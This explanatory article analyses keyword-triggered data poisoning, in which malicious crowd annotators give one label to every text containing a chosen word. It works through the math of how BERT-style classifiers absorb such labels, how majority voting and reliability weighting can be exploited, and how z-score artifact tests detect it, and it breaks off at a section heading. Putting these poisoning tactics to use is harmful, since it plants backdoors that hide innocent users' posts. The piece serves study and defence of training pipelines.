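# Keyword-triggered data poisoning of text classifiers through crowdsourced labels

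## Crowdsourced labels and an attacker who controls only them

Keyword-triggered data poisoning is an attack on text classifiers, the programs that sort posts, emails or reviews into categories. The attackers are among the people who label the example texts a classifier learns from, and they give one chosen label to every text that contains a certain ordinary word. Suppose a forum asks a few hundred volunteers to mark posts as positive, negative or neutral, to train a filter that hides negative posts. Some of the volunteers want religious talk off the forum and agree to mark every post containing "god" as negative, even "thank god, the surgery went well". If the forum trains the filter on all the volunteers' labels, and enough of the labels on "god" posts are false, the filter will hide harmless posts by people who had nothing to do with the labelling.

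Teddy Ferdinan and Jan Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, simulated an attack of this kind using fifteen chosen words, including "god". One motive they mention is political or ideological. A group agrees to target a person or topic by maliciously reporting content about it as offensive, on a platform whose systems learn from such reports.

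### How a classifier learns from labels

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists spam filtering, phishing detection and sentiment analysis among the uses of text classification. Classifiers are usually built with supervised learning. The builder collects texts x₁, …, xₙ, obtains a label yᵢ for each, and uses a training algorithm to adjust the model so that its outputs fit the labels.

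The software first turns each text into numbers. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with BERT, a language model that its makers had already trained on a large body of text. BERT converted every post into a list of 768 numbers, and one further layer converted that list into a probability for each possible label. Training then compares these probabilities with the recorded label by means of a loss function. For a single text the common choice is

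loss = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. At a probability of 0.2 the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The algorithm moves the model's parameters θ a small step in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply,

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇loss,

with η setting the size of the step. It repeats this over small batches of texts, usually going through the whole collection several times.

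This procedure does not check whether a label matches the meaning of the text. If the recorded label on the post about the surgery is "negative", the loss falls when the model raises its probability of "negative" for that post, whether or not that label is correct. Whoever supplies the labels therefore controls which labels the model is trained to predict.

### Where the labels come from

Builders often get their labels from strangers. Anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people label items for a small fee, annotated the more than 14 million images in ImageNet. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) uses this example to show how normal the practice has become. Volunteers and social network users supply labels too. Someone who clicks "report" under a post may be labelling training data without realising it.

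Each text usually goes to several people. An *annotation* is the label or labels that one person gives to one text. In the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of social-media posts labelled for hate speech, 18 annotators produced 86,529 annotations on 27,665 posts, with at least three people on every post. With so few annotators, each supplied on average about 4,800 annotations, or between 5 and 6% of the data. In a table with one row per post and one column per annotator, most cells are empty because each person labels only some of the posts.

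The builder can now either merge the annotations on each text by majority vote and train only on the winning label, or keep every annotation as a separate training example, as Ferdinan and Kocoń do. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes merging as standard practice, but one that silences minority views on subjective questions such as toxicity. Davani and colleagues give a technical reason for keeping every annotation. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators, the majority may find the phrase offensive in one post and harmless in the other, so the merged labels contradict each other even though each annotator was consistent. One compromise, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), groups annotators who tend to agree and delays merging until the model makes its prediction.

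Honest annotators disagree for all sorts of reasons. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat an annotation as a measurement that can go wrong because the item is ambiguous, because the annotator has a stable leaning, or because the annotator happens to be tired that day. For subjective tasks they also allow the true label itself to differ from one person to the next. A *malicious annotator* does something else: this person labels in order to change or damage the trained model, not to report a judgement. (Telling the two apart from the labels alone is hard, and a later section takes it up.)

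For the attacker, the choice between merging and keeping makes a large difference. Take three annotators per post, drawn at random from a large pool in which a fraction q is malicious, and suppose that no honest annotator would call the post negative. If the builder keeps every annotation, a fraction q of the annotations on "god" posts is false. If the builder merges them, a post gets the false label only when at least two of its three annotators are malicious, which happens with probability

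3q²(1 − q) + q³.

With one malicious annotator in ten, majority voting gives the false label to 2.8% of the posts, compared with 10% of the annotations. With one in five, the figures are 10.4% and 20%. Majority voting thus protects well against a small group, but the protection disappears when half the annotators are malicious. Beyond that point merging helps the attacker, and at q = 0.6 the false label wins on 64.8% of the posts. The calculation understates the attacker's success in one respect, since honest annotators will call some "god" posts negative, and one malicious vote plus one honest negative vote is enough for a majority.

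### Changing texts, labels or both

Deliberately false labels are one form of *data poisoning*. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines this as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A poisoned model may simply perform worse, or it may contain a *backdoor*, which means it behaves normally on most inputs but gives the attacker's chosen label (the *target label*) whenever a certain feature (the *trigger*) is present. In the forum example, the trigger is the word "god" and the target label is "negative".

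Researchers have studied poisoning under quite different assumptions about what the attacker can touch. Four cases matter for text.

| Attack | Changes training texts | Changes training labels | What brings on the wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted trigger | yes | yes | a word, phrase or pattern that the attacker adds to a new text |
| Clean-label backdoor | yes | no | a word, phrase or style that the attacker adds to a new text |
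| General label flipping | no | yes | no particular feature |
| Trigger keyword | no | yes | an ordinary word that people use anyway |

The classic design inserts a trigger into the text. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, took negative film reviews, inserted the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" at a random position in each, and changed the label to positive. A model trained on data that includes these reviews learns to associate the sentence with the positive label. The attacker can later add the sentence to any negative review to make the model classify it as positive, and a spammer could use the same method on an email. The attacker needs to be able to edit both the texts and the labels in the training data, and later the input to the trained model.

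A clean-label attacker controls the texts but not the labels. In the attacks on text classifiers that *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studies, every poison text is correctly labeled with the target label, and the attacker adds only a trigger, such as extra words or a paraphrase in a particular style. This can happen when outsiders submit the material and someone else labels it, as when people upload files to a malware-scanning service and antivirus software labels them. Crowdsourced annotation reverses these roles, since the platform holds the texts and outsiders supply the labels.

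The remaining two rows are *label-only attacks*, in which the attacker changes labels but not the texts or images. In general label flipping, the attacker submits wrong labels for all items or arbitrary ones, without using a trigger. This requires no skill or knowledge of the model, but NIST notes that degrading the whole model may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. In the attack with a *trigger keyword*, the attacker gives the target label to texts that already contain a chosen word and labels other texts normally.

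It is debatable whether this last attack is a backdoor. Ferdinan and Kocoń present it as similar to the usual trigger-based technique, and it is similar for the attacker, who gives the chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Under NIST's stricter definition, the attacker adds a pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, and so needs control of both training and test data. Here, the forum's users write "god" in their own posts, and the attacker doesn't need to add it. "Trigger keyword" is a reasonable name as long as it is clear that the victims supply the trigger. In this respect the attack is closer to those in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), where the attacker wants errors on a whole group of similar, naturally occurring inputs and doesn't change the inputs at test time. Posts that mention "god" are such a group. However,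 the attacker in that paper adds new examples to the training set, which an annotator cannot do.

### What a malicious annotator can and cannot do

Ferdinan and Kocoń describe a weak attacker. The malicious annotators know that somebody will train a model on their annotations, but they neither know nor care what kind of model it is. They lack advanced technical skills, have no access to the training environment, and can influence the model only through their annotations. On an ordinary labelling platform, annotators also cannot choose which texts they see or edit those texts.

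Most attackers in the research literature have more knowledge or access than a volunteer who only assigns labels, guided by a list of words. The attacker in Dai and Chen's experiment also knows nothing about the model, but has part of the training data and can add altered copies of it to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker with a separate dataset from the same source as the victim's and enough computing power to train a comparable model. Results obtained under these assumptions do not automatically apply to such a volunteer.

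An annotator who cannot write the trigger into a text has to pick one that the texts already contain, and honest annotators label those same texts. Suppose the forum has 10,000 posts with three annotations each, "god" occurs in 2% of them, and one annotator in ten is malicious. Of the 600 annotations on "god" posts, about 60 come from malicious annotators and 540 from honest ones. If all 60 are false, they make up only 0.2% of the 30,000 annotations in the dataset, so they are easy to overlook. But honest annotations still outnumber them nine to one on the "god" posts. The *corrupted share*, the fraction of annotations on trigger-keyword texts that malicious annotators have changed, is therefore at most 10%, and lower if some of the 60 would have been negative anyway.

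Choosing a different word does little to improve these odds. If the platform assigns texts at random, malicious annotators can expect to label the same fraction of the texts containing any given word as of the whole collection. A rarer word has fewer honest annotations but also proportionally fewer false ones, though for a very rare word the malicious share can by chance be much higher or lower. The choice of word does determine how many later posts the attack can reach, and Ferdinan and Kocoń took their keywords from the 500 most frequent words in their data. Dai and Chen's attacker has a much easier task because hardly any honest reviewer writes the sentence about the 3D movie, so almost every training example that contains it carries the target label.

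Researchers have shown one way around the requirement that the trigger already occur in the data, though they showed it for images and it requires a lot from the attacker. Jha and colleagues compute which labels to change so that a model trained on untouched pictures will react to a visual pattern that none of those pictures contains. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), which studies defences against this method, describes its attacker as someone who "supplies labels and nothing else". That is accurate for the training set, but the attacker must also know the trigger, be able to train several models on the images beforehand, and add the pattern to new images once the victim's model is in use.

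Malicious annotators can gain influence by increasing their numbers, either by recruiting others or by each using several accounts. Jha and colleagues think a colluding group would be hard to notice on a crowdsourcing platform because workers vary in quality and their labels are already noisy. Getting enough accounts is not much of an obstacle either. Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen reported in *The War Against Spam* that spammers used programs to create thousands of accounts and had people solve the picture puzzles meant to stop them. A "malicious annotator" in a dataset is therefore an account rather than a person, and if one in ten accounts is malicious, the share of malicious people may be far smaller.

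Organised groups have also fed false labels to Gmail's working spam filter. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or, if it was wrongly filtered, as not spam. In the system that Taylor and colleagues describe, these clicks fed into a reputation score for each sender, and the part that learned new filtering rules also relied heavily on them. Many users rarely or never clicked, so those who did had more influence. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's experience, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to skew the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. They made at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

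This is good evidence that people carry out real, coordinated label attacks, but weaker evidence for the keyword attack. The spammers wrote the emails as well as the false reports, so they controlled more than the labels, and Bursztein mentions no particular word as their trigger. He also doesn't report how far any of the attempts moved the filter. The spammers' aim was the opposite of that in the forum example, since they wanted bad messages let through. Bursztein uses a separate term, feedback weaponisation, for attacks that try to get legitimate material treated as abusive. His main example is a group of users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017. Their motive resembles that of the forum's volunteers, but their target was an app store ranking.

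### Steering predictions or lowering accuracy

Ferdinan and Kocoń's malicious annotators want to introduce unwanted behaviour into the model or, failing that, to make it perform worse. NIST classifies these aims separately. Steering the model towards predictions that suit the attacker violates its *integrity*, while degrading it until nobody can rely on it is an attack on its *availability*. The forum's volunteers are attacking integrity, because they want "god" posts hidden but don't want to change how the filter treats posts about football. A competitor who wanted the forum to give up on its filter would be attacking availability, and would have no reason to limit the attack to one word.

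Each aim needs its own measure. For steering, researchers use the *attack success rate*, the fraction of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. They normally count only inputs whose correct label is a different one, as *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) specifies. Even then, a clean model rarely has a rate of zero. In Dey and Islam's experiments, an image classifier trained on entirely correct labels still classified 6.1% of dogs as cats and 0.1% of trucks as deer when the pictures carried the trigger. Similarly, a text filter trained on honest volunteers' labels will hide some harmless posts about god, so only the excess over that rate can be attributed to the attackers. For general damage, researchers use accuracy on clean test data or a comparable score.

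A backdoor with an inserted trigger is hard to notice because ordinary test data do not contain the attacker's phrase, so the attack can succeed while accuracy on those data barely moves. A trigger keyword is easier to detect. Ordinary test data contain posts about god, and every one that the filter wrongly calls negative counts as an error. The effect on accuracy depends on how common the word is. If 2% of posts contain "god", a filter that got all of them wrong would lose at most two percentage points of overall accuracy, which a forum might attribute to chance. A set of fifteen frequent words could reduce accuracy considerably more. These estimates assume honest test labels. If the same volunteers label the test data, some of the wrong predictions will match a malicious annotation and count as correct.

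## How corrupted labels tie a word to a class

A short formula captures the rule that a malicious annotator follows in a keyword attack. Let K be the set of trigger keywords, and let y_ℓ be 1 if the annotator honestly thinks that label ℓ fits the text and 0 if not. The annotator then submits

- ỹ_target = 1, and ỹ_ℓ = 0 for every other label ℓ, if the text contains a word in K;
- ỹ_ℓ = y_ℓ for every label ℓ, if it contains none.

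Ferdinan and Kocoń use this rule with Negative as the target and Positive, Neutral and Ambiguous as the other labels. Annotators in their dataset may give a text several labels, so the rule removes labels as well as adding one. In one of their experiments, malicious annotators corrupt a given annotation only with probability c, the *compromise probability*. If they supply a share s of the annotations on trigger texts, the corrupted share of those annotations is ρ = s × c.

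In the calculations below, ρ counts every annotation to which a malicious annotator applied the rule, including those that would have been negative anyway.

### What the model learns from the mixture

Take the forum's posts that contain "god", and let m be the proportion of honest annotations that call them negative. If malicious annotators receive the same mix of posts as everyone else, a share 1 − ρ of the annotations is negative with frequency m, and the remaining share ρ is always negative. The recorded proportion is

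m′ = (1 − ρ)m + ρ.

Ferdinan and Kocoń train their models on squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the recorded 0 or 1. If a model gives the same prediction p to all "god" posts, its average squared error is

m′(1 − p)² + (1 − m′)p² = m′(1 − m′) + (p − m′)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = m′. The best single prediction is therefore the average of the recorded labels, including the false ones. The logarithmic loss from the previous section gives the same best prediction.

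As an idealised example, suppose honest annotators call 30% of "god" posts negative and the corrupted share is 25%. The prediction for Negative rises from 0.3 to 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.475. The prediction for any other label that honest annotators also give 30% of the time falls to 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225.

Training raises the prediction to 0.475 because the corrections no longer cancel at 0.3. When the prediction is 0.3, each negative annotation pushes it up in proportion to 0.7, and every other annotation pushes it down in proportion to 0.3. On honest data, 30% of the annotations are negative, so the upward total (0.3 × 0.7) equals the downward total (0.7 × 0.3). On the poisoned data, 47.5% are negative, so the upward total is 0.475 × 0.7 ≈ 0.33 and the downward total is 0.525 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16. The algorithm therefore keeps raising the prediction until the two totals are equal again.

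A useful classifier gives different posts different scores, and the same relation holds post by post. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive a general formula for labels that flip with a probability depending on the item and on its true label. If non-negative labels on "god" posts turn negative at rate ρ and negative ones never change, their formula becomes

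h′ = (1 − ρ)h + ρ,

where h is the chance that an honest annotator would call this particular post negative. At ρ = 0.25, "thank god, the surgery went well", with h = 0.02, moves to 0.265. An angry post with h = 0.9 moves only to 0.925. The attack thus distorts most the scores of posts that hardly anyone would call negative. It leaves the order among "god" posts unchanged but lifts them past other posts: one with h = 0.2 now scores 0.4, above a football post at 0.3.

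Solving the formula for h gives h = (h′ − ρ)/(1 − ρ). A builder who knew the keywords and the corrupted share could correct the scores exactly, but a builder under attack normally knows neither.

The damage to honest users can be expressed as a fall in R², the share of the variation in their labels that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels, which for a yes/no label is m(1 − m). Predicting m for every "god" post gives an R² of zero, and predicting m′ instead adds (m′ − m)² to the error. For the target label the loss of R² is

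ρ²(1 − m)² / (m(1 − m)),

which for m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.25 is 0.146, or about 15 percentage points. For another label with the same m it is ρ²m² / (m(1 − m)), about 3 points. The attack raises the target label by ρ(1 − m) and lowers the other by only ρm, so most of the harm falls on the target.

Because the loss depends on ρ², small groups do little harm by this measure. The target label loses about 2 points at a corrupted share of 10% and 58 points at 50%. The loss is much larger for a rare target label, reaching 56 points at a corrupted share of 25% when m = 0.1. A model that can distinguish between "god" posts loses slightly more than one that gives them all the same score. If it accounted for a quarter of the variation before the attack, the loss in the worked example is 16 points instead of 15.

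All these figures are for tests on trigger texts alone. If only 2% of the test posts contain "god", the 15 points shrink to about 0.3 over the whole test set. The figures also assume that training reaches the average of the recorded labels. The networks that Ferdinan and Kocoń tested had limited data and other sources of error, so the calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

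### Why scores move before decisions

A filter that hides every post with a negative score above 0.5 turns the score into a yes/no decision. For a post with honest rate m, the decision flips only when (1 − ρ)m + ρ is greater than 0.5, which means

ρ > (0.5 − m)/(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, the threshold is a corrupted share of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A share of 25% raises the score from 0.3 to 0.475, which is still below the cutoff of 0.5, so the filter's decision doesn't change. R² falls with every movement of the score, but accuracy changes only when a score crosses the cutoff.

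The posts whose scores move most are also the hardest to push across the threshold. The post about the surgery has an honest rate of 0.02 and stays visible until 49% of the annotations are corrupt. When 25% are corrupt, a post changes sides only if between a third and a half of honest annotators called it negative.

This protection depends on the cut-off. A forum that hides anything scoring above 0.25 would hide the surgery post at a corrupted share of about 23%. A classifier that picks the label with the highest score also fails at a lower corrupted share, because the attack lowers the scores of competing labels while raising the target's. If half of honest annotators call a post positive and 30% call it negative, Negative overtakes Positive at a corrupted share of about 17%.

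Ordinary carelessness has a different effect. Suppose annotators mistakenly change a quarter of negative labels to non-negative and a quarter of non-negative labels to negative. A post with an honest rate of 0.3 then moves to 0.4. These errors pull every rate towards 0.5 but never past it. Menon and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best yes/no classifier at a cut-off of 0.5 is the same with or without such errors, as long as the error rate is below one half. The proof does not cover the keyword attack, in which all the errors go the same way. A classifier that performs well with 25% random label noise may therefore not perform well with 25% corruption on "god" posts.

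### What majority voting changes

So far every annotation has counted as a separate training example. If the builder merges them by majority vote instead, the previous section's calculation for three annotators extends to five. With q again the malicious fraction of a large pool, malicious annotators form a majority on a post with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

| Malicious-annotator ratio | Malicious share of annotations | Posts with a malicious majority, three annotators | Posts with a malicious majority, five annotators |
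|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding annotators helps while fewer than half are malicious, but at 30% the improvement is already modest.

The table counts only cases where malicious annotators form a majority by themselves, but how well the vote protects the labels also depends on how much honest annotators agree. Suppose again that 30% of honest annotations on "god" posts are negative and that one annotator in ten is malicious. If honest annotators always agree, the attack raises the proportion of merged labels that are negative from 30% to 30.6%. If instead each honest annotator independently has a 30% chance of calling any given post negative, the attack raises that proportion from 16% to 27%, because two malicious votes and one honest negative vote are enough for a majority. Merging can therefore make a small attack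 worse on subjective questions, since the negative share rises by more than 10 points, compared with 7 points if the builder keeps every annotation.

Some dataset builders also accept labels that fall short of a majority. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built *GoEmotions*, the collection of Reddit comments that Ferdinan and Kocoń used. They had three people label each comment and added two more only if no two of the three agreed on an emotion. For their own classifier, they then discarded any emotion that only one person had chosen, so two matching votes were enough to keep a label, even out of five. If 10% of annotators were malicious and always picked the same emotion, they would get that label accepted 8.1% of the time on comments where honest annotators never agree, nine times as often as under a five-person majority.

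The calculation of malicious majorities also assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same q. But some annotators do far more work than others. Davani and colleagues report that the 82 people who labelled their part of GoEmotions handled 2,371 comments each on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,180. Eight malicious annotators picked at random from such a group would supply about 10% of the annotations on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Their share would therefore often be 7% or 13%, and they could increase it by labelling more comments. So q should be the malicious share of the annotations, not of the people.

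Malicious accounts do more damage when they coordinate. If they can choose which posts they label, they can label each one in groups of three and waste no votes. With 10% of all annotations, they could decide the labels of up to 17% of posts instead of 0.9%. They could also search for "god" and label only those posts. A platform that assigns texts at random prevents this, but a social network that learns from its "report" button does not. Davani and colleagues make a related criticism of majority voting, which treats an annotator's judgements on different texts as unrelated even though they often share the same leaning. A malicious annotator is an extreme case because they give every "god" post the same label.

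Some systems give reliable workers more weight, but a coordinated group can exploit this. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked methods that estimate a worker's reliability from how close their answers are to the combined answer. If malicious workers move the combined answer towards their own, the method gives them more weight and honest workers less. In one test, workers rated the sentiment of 700 documents on a scale from −100 to 100, and an attack with 10% malicious workers raised the average error to 93.69. The attack maximises squared differences. If the reported error is also squared, 93.69 corresponds to about ten points on the scale. The strongest attacker they tested knows every honest answer and how the system combines them, which is much more than the forum's volunteers know.

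Voting does not protect against someone changing the labels afterwards. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists an employee of a data provider with access to the label fields as one realistic source of label-only corruption. Such an employee could edit the merged labels directly and choose what share of them to corrupt.

### The word as a statistical shortcut

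The training algorithm receives no list of trigger keywords, so it must learn the link to "god" from the data. In a simple model that adds up one adjustable weight per word and is trained under squared error, training ends when, for every word, the errors on all texts containing that word sum to zero. If a quarter of the annotations on "god" posts are corrupt, this happens only once the average prediction on those posts has risen to the average recorded label. Raising the weight of "god" achieves this, whereas raising the weight of "surgery" or "thank" would create errors on the many posts with uncorrupted labels that contain those words but not "god".

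A language model such as BERT converts each word into its own list of numbers, rather than a single weight, before combining them, and training can adjust those lists. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Graf, Liu and Chen (2024) view a backdoor as essentially a deliberate shortcut from a trigger to a target label. Ordinary datasets contain many accidental shortcuts, and research on those helps explain the attack.

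Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should reveal the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader looks at how the words combine. They call a task a *competency problem* if every label is equally likely given any one word, and they treat any departure from this in a dataset as an *artifact*. To find artifacts, they calculate for each word and label

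z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the proportion of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the proportion expected if the word carried no information. The score measures how many standard errors separate the observed proportion from the expected one. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. For unbalanced labels one can set p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset, as Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) do in *BITE*.

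Testing thousands of words produces some high scores by chance, so Gardner and colleagues use a strict z-score threshold of about 5, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across a vocabulary of 28,000 words to 1%. Many words exceeded this threshold in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some were very common words, such as "for" and "to", that were only slightly associated with one label.

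Suppose that Negative makes up 30% of the forum's annotations overall and 30% of the honest ones on "god" posts. The expected score for "god" after an attack is then

z = ρ√(n(1 − m)/m).

With 600 annotations on "god" posts, a corrupted share of 10% gives a z-score of 3.7, which would not stand out among 28,000 words. A share of 25% gives 9.4. At 10%, the forum would need about 1,100 annotations to cross the threshold. The formula treats annotations as independent, so it somewhat overstates the evidence from several annotations on the same post. The square of this z-score divided by n equals the loss of R² calculated earlier. A larger dataset therefore makes it more certain that the link exists without making the link stronger.

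A link between a word and a label does harm only if models learn it. Gardner and colleagues tested this by taking the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label and the 50 with the lowest, and giving them one at a time to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave "implies" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for its high-scoring words than for its low-scoring ones. The difference was 12.5 points for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On a dataset about a hundred times smaller, it was only 2.2 points. These results support the idea that models learn modest links between common words and labels, but need a lot of data to do so. A single word is an unusual input, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the test may not show how the model treats the same word in a sentence.

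Their account of how artifacts arise can also be used to gauge the attack. They imagine a person who collects examples but rejects a fraction r of those that pair a certain word with the "wrong" one of two labels. If the two labels start out evenly split, the favoured label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word. A corrupted share of 25% gives the same proportion as r = 0.4, so for this one word it is statistically indistinguishable from honest annotation of a collection that left out 40% of the non-negative examples.

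Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that almost every word is correlated with some label, so correlation alone can't show which links are harmful. In restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the task, which word and label counts don't provide. He also uses a toy grammar to show that even "not" is uninformative only if negation is perfectly balanced across the labels, which almost never happens in real text.

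His substitution test separates honest from malicious annotations better than the z-score does. When "thank god, the surgery went well" becomes "thank goodness, the surgery went well", an honest annotator gives the same label as before, while a malicious annotator switches from negative to the honest label. The word "god" does cause some of the labels in the poisoned training data, so a model that learns this has learned something true about the annotators. Its prediction is wrong for honest users because the word does not have that effect on their judgements.

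### Rare words, negative words and words in every text

A rare word is a poor choice for a label-only attacker. Suppose a word appears in four posts with three annotations each, and one annotator in ten is malicious. There is a 28% chance that none of the twelve annotations comes from a malicious annotator, and an 11% chance that three or more do. Even if a quarter of the annotations are corrupt and m = 0.3, the expected z-score is only 1.3, so the training data contain little evidence linking the word to the class. An inserted trigger, such as the sentence about the 3D movie, avoids this problem because its corrupted share is close to 100%, and about a dozen examples are enough to reach a z-score of 5.

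The attack has less effect when the word already leans negative. Ferdinan and Kocoń's fifteen keywords include "fuck", "fucking", "shit" and "dumb", which Demszky and colleagues had found to be among the words most strongly associated with anger or annoyance in the honest labels. If honest annotators call 70% of the posts with such a word negative, a corrupted share of 25% raises the score only to 0.775. R² on Negative falls by less than 3 points, compared with 15 for a word with m = 0.3, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would hide a typical post of this kind even without the attack. The attack harms people who swear when they are pleased. The score for a post such as "fucking brilliant" rises from an honest rate of 0.05 to 0.29.

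The z-score is also poor at revealing an attack on such a word. With 600 annotations and p₀ = 0.3, it is already 21 before the attack and rises to about 25. A builder would need to know how honest annotators use the word to recognise the rise, which the poisoned dataset alone doesn't show.

If every text contains a trigger keyword, the attack can't link the keywords as a group to a class. This was true of Ferdinan and Kocoń's first experiment, which kept only texts with at least one of the fifteen keywords. The texts with a keyword are then the whole dataset, so the proportion of negative annotations among them, p̂, equals the overall proportion, p₀, and the z-score for "contains a keyword" is zero however many annotations are corrupt. A model can fit the false labels just as well by raising its negative score for every text.

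The corruption makes the Negative label depend less on which keyword a text contains. Suppose that honest annotators call 20% of "god" texts and 60% of "shit" texts negative. A corrupted share of 25% raises these rates to 40% and 70%, so the gap between the two words shrinks from 40 points to 30. In general, a corrupted share of ρ multiplies the gap by 1 − ρ.

Predictions for honest users still get worse by the amounts calculated above. Half the annotators in that experiment were malicious, and their compromise probability went up to 0.5, so if both halves contributed equal numbers of annotations, the corrupted share reached about 25%, as in the worked example. But the same harm would follow if the malicious annotators ignored the words and marked a random quarter of all annotations negative. The experiment therefore tests how false labels that all err in the same direction affect a model,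 and can't show whether the model learned to associate "god" with the negative class. Testing that requires texts without keywords for comparison, which Ferdinan and Kocoń included in their second experiment.

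## The simulated attack on the GoEmotions dataset

Simulating a keyword attack requires a dataset that records who made each annotation, so that the researcher can make some annotators malicious and leave the others unchanged. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, count GoEmotions among a small but growing number of datasets that include this information. Demszky and colleagues released GoEmotions in a simplified version, which gives each Reddit comment a single set of labels, and a raw version, which has one row per annotation and a number that identifies the annotator. Ferdinan and Kocoń report 211,225 annotations, the same as the number of rows in the raw version.

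### From Reddit comments to annotations

Demszky and colleagues started with Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019. They excluded forums with fewer than 10,000 comments, forums with adult content, and comments containing words from a list of offensive terms. They kept comments with milder swear words because they considered these central to learning about negative emotions. They then selected comments of 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks, and used a preliminary classifier to reduce the number of comments expressing the most common emotions. This left 315,000 comments from 482 forums, and they randomly sampled these for annotation.

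The finished dataset has about 58,000 comments (58,009 by its creators' count, 58,011 by that of Ferdinan and Kocoń) and 82 annotators, all native English speakers from India. On average, each comment received 3.6 annotations and each annotator made about 2,600. Annotators saw only the comment, without its author or forum, and had to mark the emotions the writer expressed. They chose from 27 emotions and Neutral, and could select several if they were reasonably confident of each. If a comment was too unclear to judge, they could tick a box and leave the emotions blank. Öhman and colleagues found 3,411 such annotations, or 1.6% of the total.

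Honest annotators often disagreed. At least two people chose the same emotion on 94% of the comments, but three or more did so on only 31%. *Emo Pillars* (2025), which uses GoEmotions to test emotion classifiers, lists rather low annotator agreement as one of the dataset's drawbacks. Some of the disagreement comes from personal habit. Öhman and colleagues found that most annotators used about as many labels per comment as others who had labelled the same comments, but one used almost two more.

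### Four labels instead of 28

The 28 labels differ widely in frequency. Neutral accounts for 26% of all labels, and admiration is 30 times as common as grief. Ferdinan and Kocoń predict four broader sentiments instead, because they expect this imbalance to make the results hard to interpret.

As the previous section showed, R² falls more for rarer target labels, and with 28 labels the differences would be very large. When 10% of the labels are corrupted, R² falls by 99 percentage points for a label that honest annotators give to 1% of texts, but by about 2 for a label they give to 30%. The damage would then depend more on how rare the chosen emotion is than on how strong the attack is.

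Rare emotions are also hard to predict. Demszky and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the 28 labels and measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The classifier averaged 0.46 and scored 0 on grief, so an attack could hardly have made it worse at recognising grief. The average rose to 0.69 when they grouped the labels by sentiment.

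| Sentiment | Original labels |
|---|---|
| Positive | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
| Negative | anger, annoyance, disappointment, disapproval, disgust, embarrassment, fear, grief, nervousness, remorse, sadness |
| Ambiguous | confusion, curiosity, realization, surprise |
| Neutral | neutral |

Demszky and colleagues, who created GoEmotions, first assigned the emotions to these sentiment groups and then found that statistical clusters in the annotations matched the groups closely. The match is slightly less impressive because the annotators had chosen their labels from a table already arranged by sentiment. Ferdinan and Kocoń mistakenly describe the grouping as the result of a sentiment analysis by the dataset's creators.

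Grouping the emotions makes the attack easier to coordinate. On the original form, a malicious annotator would have to tick a specific emotion, such as anger or disgust. After grouping, any of eleven emotions produces the same Negative label, so annotators working together don't need to agree on one. However, grouping also means the experiments can't detect an attack within a sentiment, such as one that makes sad comments look angry.

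### The fifteen keywords

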